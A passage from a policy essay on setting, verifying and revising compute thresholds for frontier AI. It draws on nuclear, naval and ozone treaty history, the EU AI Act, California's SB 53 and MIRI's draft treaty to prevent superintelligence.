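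They also propose something closer to the fairing on the B-52G. Engineers would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and severely restrict the data that can pass between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data. At four bytes per token, writing 50 tokens a second for each of 10,000 users takes about two megabytes a second. Training a model of 500 billion parameters across the groups would require them to exchange up to a terabyte at every step. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, although the limit would need a wide margin because developers can compress what they send.

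External verifiability, which California's law directs reviewers to consider, is much easier to achieve when a government regulates its own companies than between rival states, where Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would work. A government can demand records and punish companies for false ones, and it doesn't threaten their survival the way a hostile army threatens a state's.

### Lines that need access to the model

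None of these tools would show whether a model is above a capability threshold. Someone has to test the model itself, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the testers must also know it is the same model the developer uses. Some chips can run a test in a sealed environment, where both sides approve the code and neither sees the other's data. In 2024 such chips were probably not secure enough against a determined government, and even a secure test gives poor results if its questions are poor.

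Secrecy is also a bigger problem for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds. Stating that a training run used less than 10^26 operations reveals little, but an inspectors' finding that a model can break into well-defended military networks is itself a military secret. Covers and sealed environments can't help, because the state wants to hide the same fact that inspectors need to judge compliance.

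Checking an autonomy threshold requires even wider access, since inspectors would have to see who approves experiments and how much of the work agents do. They would in effect be observing the whole research programme. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its assessment, but a Chinese inspector would presumably see far less.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that compute checks have a subtler weakness. It describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size. Each would have some warning of what the other was building, and neither would have to stop.

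Suppose a data center sends only one signed message a day, stating that it is under the limit. Over a year, gaps and delays could show when its equipment fails and how often the laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, the messages might reveal the schedule for the next model. A rival can also store the messages and analyse them again in five years with better AI.

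A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which adds to the government's fear. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can "narrow the space for agreement". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of catching a cheater, but the monitoring side also learns more about how to fight the country it monitors.

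There is better historical evidence for the opposite effect. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making SALT I possible after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. But those satellites needed no permission from the country they observed, whereas compute checks depend on a state agreeing to send the data. Daley's loop is plausible for checks that need this kind of agreement, but nobody has yet tried to negotiate one, so the loop remains a prediction.

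His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to require that the inspected state be able to check for itself what the monitor collected and kept, instead of trusting a promise to ignore the rest. He calls it conjecture whether this can work for frontier computing against a rival government. He also wants joint technical trials before governments fix their positions. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

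### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because it intends to break it. American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They add that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (By their own account, an AI model wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

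The point about the model is right, but it is an objection to rules about use. The further claim that computing power and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings" is much harder to defend, since inspectors could count chips now if governments let them in. Such an inspection would not depend on Chinese courts either.

Coe and Vaynman reply more generally that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants a deal can give the other side more access until it is satisfied. If the monitoring is good enough, neither side has to trust the other's intentions. On this view, the question about China is how much access it would allow, and what the United States would allow in return.

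The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for each kind of nuclear treaty, and those systems caught the few known serious violations. A perfectly hidden violation, however, would not appear in the record. Earlier systems did fail. International inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared ones.

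An AI agreement would have the same weak point. Inspectors could count every chip in a declared data center and still miss chips that the government never declared. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the few factories that make them, which is more promising than searching for secret buildings. Tracking would require access to China's own chip factories and would be least reliable for chips made before the agreement began.

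Catching a violation also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Dodge and Hochberg's article, says that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The dispute over the 9M729 missile gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but stayed in it for five more years. Daley proposes agreeing on graduated penalties beforehand and checking training runs while they are under way, because a finished model can be copied before anyone responds.

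Dodge and Hochberg also argue that because China is behind, it gains from anything that slows the leader, whether or not it cheats. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join even a system of warnings. Better inspections would not change that, because the leader would object to the agreement even if China kept every promise in it.

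## Setting the number and keeping it current

Even two governments that completely trusted each other's inspectors would have to agree on a number. Disagreement over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year helped prevent a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963. A number that suits everyone at the signing can be badly wrong a few years later, so negotiators also have to decide who may change it.

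### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs of the time detected most underground tests, but their readings did not always distinguish tests from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send teams each year to the sites of some suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. Its demand fell from about 20 visits in 1960 to between eight and ten in 1962, partly because new research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than American analysts had assumed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three visits in December 1962. Two months later the Americans lowered their demand to seven, and neither side changed its number again.

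Seismology could rule out absurd figures, but it could not choose between three and seven. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. The chance that three inspections would find at least one test is:

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48) ≈ 28 percent

With seven inspections the chance rises to about 55 percent. Whether that is enough to deter a cheat, and how much spying a government should accept in return, cannot be calculated. President Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. He also believed that American officials had told his diplomats about three would be enough, which the American negotiator denied.

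The two sides never settled how large an area an inspection could cover or whether the team could drill. Three inspections with wide search areas and drilling rigs might have found more than seven without them, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss such details until they had agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

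The same is true of compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides developers into two groups, and it calls for "pragmatic compromises" between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what regulators can measure. No experiment will show that 10^26 operations is right and 8 × 10^25 wrong. Legislators can defend any figure within a wide range, and choosing among them is a political decision.

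### How treaties changed their own limits

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had an "escalator clause" for raising its limits. Britain, France and the United States signed the treaty after Japan walked out of the conference. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused. If a country outside the treaty exceeded the tonnage limit, any member could do the same after notifying the other members and consulting them for three months.

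In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships, and Japan would not say. They invoked the clause on 31 March and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June. They acted quickly, but the new limit was a guess. Japan had already started the *Yamato*, which came to about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

The gun clause also affected ships that were already being designed. Britain needed ships soon and had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class, so it kept them. The United States switched its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns, but had already designed the armour to stop 14-inch shells.

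The nuclear treaties relied on standing commissions instead. In SALT's Standing Consultative Commission, American and Soviet officials met privately at least twice a year and worked out detailed procedures for dismantling launchers. START I and New START had similar bodies. New START's commission could change the treaty's technical protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. It could revise an inspection procedure, for example, but not the limit of 1,550 warheads. The commission needed both governments' agreement to make any decision, or even to meet. Russia postponed a session planned for November 2022, and the commission never met again.

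The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further. It limits gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members can "adjust" the limits on any gas it already covers, and an adjustment binds all of them about six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. They must first try for consensus, which they have always reached. If they failed, they would need a two-thirds majority that included most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

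The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. Adjustments cannot add new gases. To limit HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, members had to negotiate an amendment in 2016, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

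The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among 35 governments to restrict exports of missiles and drones, and every member has a veto. Its strictest category covers anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which members should normally refuse to export. The 500 kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. By the late 2010s the same rule covered large surveillance drones, which the United States wanted to sell.

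The United States proposed moving drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour into a looser category, but could not persuade every member. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat them that way anyway. The Reaper, one of the drones it most wanted to export, flies at less than 500 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the US government went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft. The agreed text stayed the same throughout, because members could veto a new rule, but the veto did not prevent the United States from reinterpreting the existing one.

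| Rule | Who decides | Agreement needed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London treaty, tonnage | Any member, once an outsider exceeds the limit | None, after consultation | Three months | Limit rose from 35,000 to 45,000 tons |
| SALT and START commissions | Both governments | Both | None fixed | New procedures, same limits |
| Montreal adjustments | All members | Consensus, or two thirds with both groups of countries | About six months | Halving of CFCs became a full phase-out |
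| Missile regime | 35 governments | Consensus | None fixed | No agreed change for drones; looser American practice |

Members changed the chemical weapons lists for the first time in 2019. The lists have their own simplified procedure, but it adds named substances rather than changing a limit.

### Europe's power to move the line

On paper, the EU's AI Act has a procedure nearly as strong as Montreal's. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes using powers given to it by legislators. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend that by three more, but neither has to vote in favour.

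The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The threshold in the text in force on 27 July 2026 was still 10^25, although legislators had amended other parts of the Act. The phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, even though "shall" sounds like an order.

The threshold has been under discussion for well over a year. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*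 (Bertuzzi, 2026). In the autumn, its visible work on these models was mostly enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents.

There is a reasonable case for raising the figure. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, some of the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have the heavier duties. They reasoned that the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. The number of models above 10^25 is growing well beyond what that assumption suggests.

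Raising the threshold tenfold would reduce that number by only about half. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computation available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. The ranges were wide (103 to 306 and 45 to 148), and some of the models would never be on sale in Europe.

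Since a single revision would soon be out of date, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the harder problem of how an expert panel would choose the new number. It suggests testing models for known dangerous abilities and using the results to adjust the compute threshold over time. The experts would then have something to measure, as ozone scientists did with the atmosphere, but their measurements would be much less reliable.

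### California's yearly report

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it does not make the decision. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. It must prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law will cover them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. It must also consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards.

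These criteria favour compute thresholds. A capability threshold does badly on the first, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and it probably does badly on the other two as well.

However, the criteria give almost no guidance on the value. Thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are equally simple, and a developer can predict equally early whether it will cross each one. A department that followed the criteria carefully could conclude that California should keep measuring compute and still not know where to set the threshold. The only instruction that bears on the value is to ask whether "frontier developers" are still at the frontier, and that mostly favors raising the threshold.

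An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, so a recommendation has no effect until they pass another law. If they accepted the first report in their 2027 session, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, better methods could have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third.

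Elected legislators are arguably the right people to decide who has legal duties, and a company can plan around a number that only a new statute can change. But each update to the threshold requires a majority that wants to reopen the whole subject.

### A line that follows the leading models

A relative threshold would not need these votes. The law would cover every model trained with, say, at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. By contrast, the number of models above any fixed threshold would grow faster every year.

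Developers put most of their training computation into the biggest models, which explains this stability. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went into models that used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest. If that share holds and the largest run grows roughly as fast as the total, the number of models in the top group will stay about the same. The forecast would fail if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, because the rule might then cover only that company.

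With leading models at about 10^27 operations, a one-tenth rule would set the threshold at 10^26, the same as in the American state laws. If the largest run grew fourfold over the next year, the relative threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 while the state laws' threshold stayed at 10^26. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in December 2027 would then have no duties under the relative rule, even though the same run would be covered today and a year of better methods would make the resulting model stronger.

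A relative threshold can therefore only rise. That suits a law aimed at unfamiliar new abilities, but not one aimed at help with biological weapons.

Developers would also have trouble knowing whether they were over the line, because it would depend on a rival's training run, and rivals often keep their compute totals secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce a line each January for runs that start that year. But if the line were one-tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn that run's size, so the regulator would probably have to round the figure.

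### A draft treaty with a limit of 10^24

The most detailed proposal for an international compute limit starts from a much more alarming view of the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they say could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that no government is close to accepting the treaty.

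The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft uses proxies and assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build a superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |
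| 10^22 up to those limits | Declared in advance, approved by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, monitored |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

An international body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. People could keep using existing models of any size. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

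Some of the draft's counting rules are careful. Chips can perform more operations per second if they use shorter numbers, so a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. But the articles that set the limits apply them to each run and do not add successive runs together, whereas California's law does. A developer could improve an old model through a long series of runs just below 10^22 without asking anyone. Inspectors would see larger runs and could refuse them.

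The 10^24 limit is about a thousandth of what leading models now use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. MIRI also wanted a margin for progress during the one or two years it imagined would pass before the treaty took effect.

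MIRI describes the limit as a little below the training compute of models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. At a threefold efficiency gain a year, that margin disappears quickly:

4 × 10^24 ÷ 3^1.26 ≈ 10^24

In about 15 months, a developer could build the equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit. Thirteen of those months have already passed, and MIRI thinks recent gains have been faster than threefold. This shows that a figure chosen with a deliberate margin needs revising before negotiators could have met. It doesn't show that 10^24 is now dangerous, because DeepSeek-R1 was not a superintelligence.

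This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. Without such a ban, Scher and colleagues argue, the limits would have to fall by a factor of three each year until they covered ordinary home computers. The ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, because governments would have to monitor what thousands of researchers think about and discuss. But the logic is sound, because a fixed compute limit keeps the same effect only if training methods stop improving.

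The fog comparison is less persuasive as a reason for choosing 10^24. It supports caution for somebody who already believes a cliff is nearby, but it fits 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. The practical considerations don't settle the matter either. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, which favours a higher limit. It calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24. That assumes full 16-bit speed, and at the efficiency used in earlier examples they would need about five years. MIRI says it isn't committed to its figures.

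### Thirty days and two vetoes

The draft splits the power to change its limits between a technical body under a director-general and an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose new figures, which either council member could veto.

If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The EU's code of practice might be a milder parallel, since the same drafters wanted it to allow emergency updates to take effect immediately in very rare cases.

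Scher and colleagues say the need for consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. Either country could block a proposal to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25, but either could also block a reduction. Suppose researchers found a training method ten times as efficient, despite the ban. The director-general could cut the limit to 10^23 that day, but a month later one government could restore 10^24 by withholding its approval. The limit would then allow ten times as much capability as its drafters intended, even though no one had voted to loosen it.

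Formal amendments would also need only the council's consensus. A country outside the council could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but two governments could rewrite its obligations without its vote. The Montreal Protocol also binds outvoted members, but they take part in the vote, and developing countries can block it as a group. Many governments would probably find MIRI's version hard to accept. MIRI chose it for speed and leaves room for more countries to join the council.

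### How an agreement ends

Under MIRI's draft treaty, withdrawing would hardly free a country from the limits. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms treaties, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Afterwards the remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building a superintelligence.

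Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop, takes national freedom of action more seriously. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by how well they track the danger, how clearly everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

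No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is clear and has plenty of precedent, but the danger might be greater on that date than at the start, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final year preparing enormous training runs. Ending the limits when experts find that AI has become safe would track the danger better, but experts disagree and governments might reject their finding. Requiring that there be no serious AI incidents would tempt anyone who wanted to keep the limits to cause one.

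Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, any member could leave early with four months' notice.

He bases the four months' notice on construction times. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would want to be free of the limits before it finished its data center, and the fastest large one so far took about four months to build. That notice period is reasonable if the main worry is an outsider, but it looks short if the worry is a member, because a country with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Its rivals might then face the finished model six months after receiving its notice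 of withdrawal.

The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree. MIRI's limits would stay in force indefinitely, while Finke's would end unless the members chose to extend them, so a government that wanted to end Finke's limits would only have to wait. New START expired in much the same way in February 2026. The Washington Naval Treaty could have continued after 1936, but any member could end it for all with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. On the other hand, a government is more likely to sign an agreement it can leave, and a five-year limit would restrain governments more than a permanent one that none of them accepted.

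### Predictability and the direction of change

Companies and regulators often treat predictability and adaptability as opposites. For scheduled revisions the conflict is smaller than it seems. Suppose a regulator announced a new threshold every January and applied it only to training runs that began six months later. At a threefold efficiency gain a year, the delay would let capability at the threshold drift by a factor of:

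3^0.5 ≈ 1.7

That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the efficiency estimates, and no developer would have to change a run halfway through, as the British and American navies had to reconsider half-designed battleships. Waiting three years between revisions, as with MIRI's review conferences, would let the error grow to a factor of 27. The conflict is sharper in an emergency, when a regulator may have to stop a run that was legal when it started. A short emergency power that expires automatically is a fair compromise, as long as one reluctant government can't block what comes next.

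The bigger worry is that revisions tend to loosen controls. The escalator clause could only raise limits. American officials repeatedly raised the old limits on computer exports, and the reinterpretation of the missile regime made sales easier. France and Germany want Europe to raise its AI threshold. Companies above a threshold know who they are and can lobby to raise it, while the people a lower threshold would protect mostly don't know they need it. Revisions do sometimes tighten controls, as in 1993, when the missile regime was widened to cover missiles of any size intended for chemical or biological weapons.

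The Montreal Protocol is the strongest counterexample, since its members repeatedly tightened the limits on CFCs. They had regular scientific assessments, a voting rule under which no single government could block a change, and a fund to help poorer countries comply. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so some gained from a faster phase-out.

AI regulators could copy the Montreal Protocol's assessments and voting rule, but not its most helpful feature, which was that it limited the harmful substance itself. A manufacturer that learned to make refrigerators without CFCs removed their danger to the ozone layer, whereas a developer that learns to build the same model with a tenth of the computation can take it below the threshold without making it any safer. A stricter compute threshold gives developers more reason to look for such methods, and each one they find gives regulators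 a reason to lower the threshold again.
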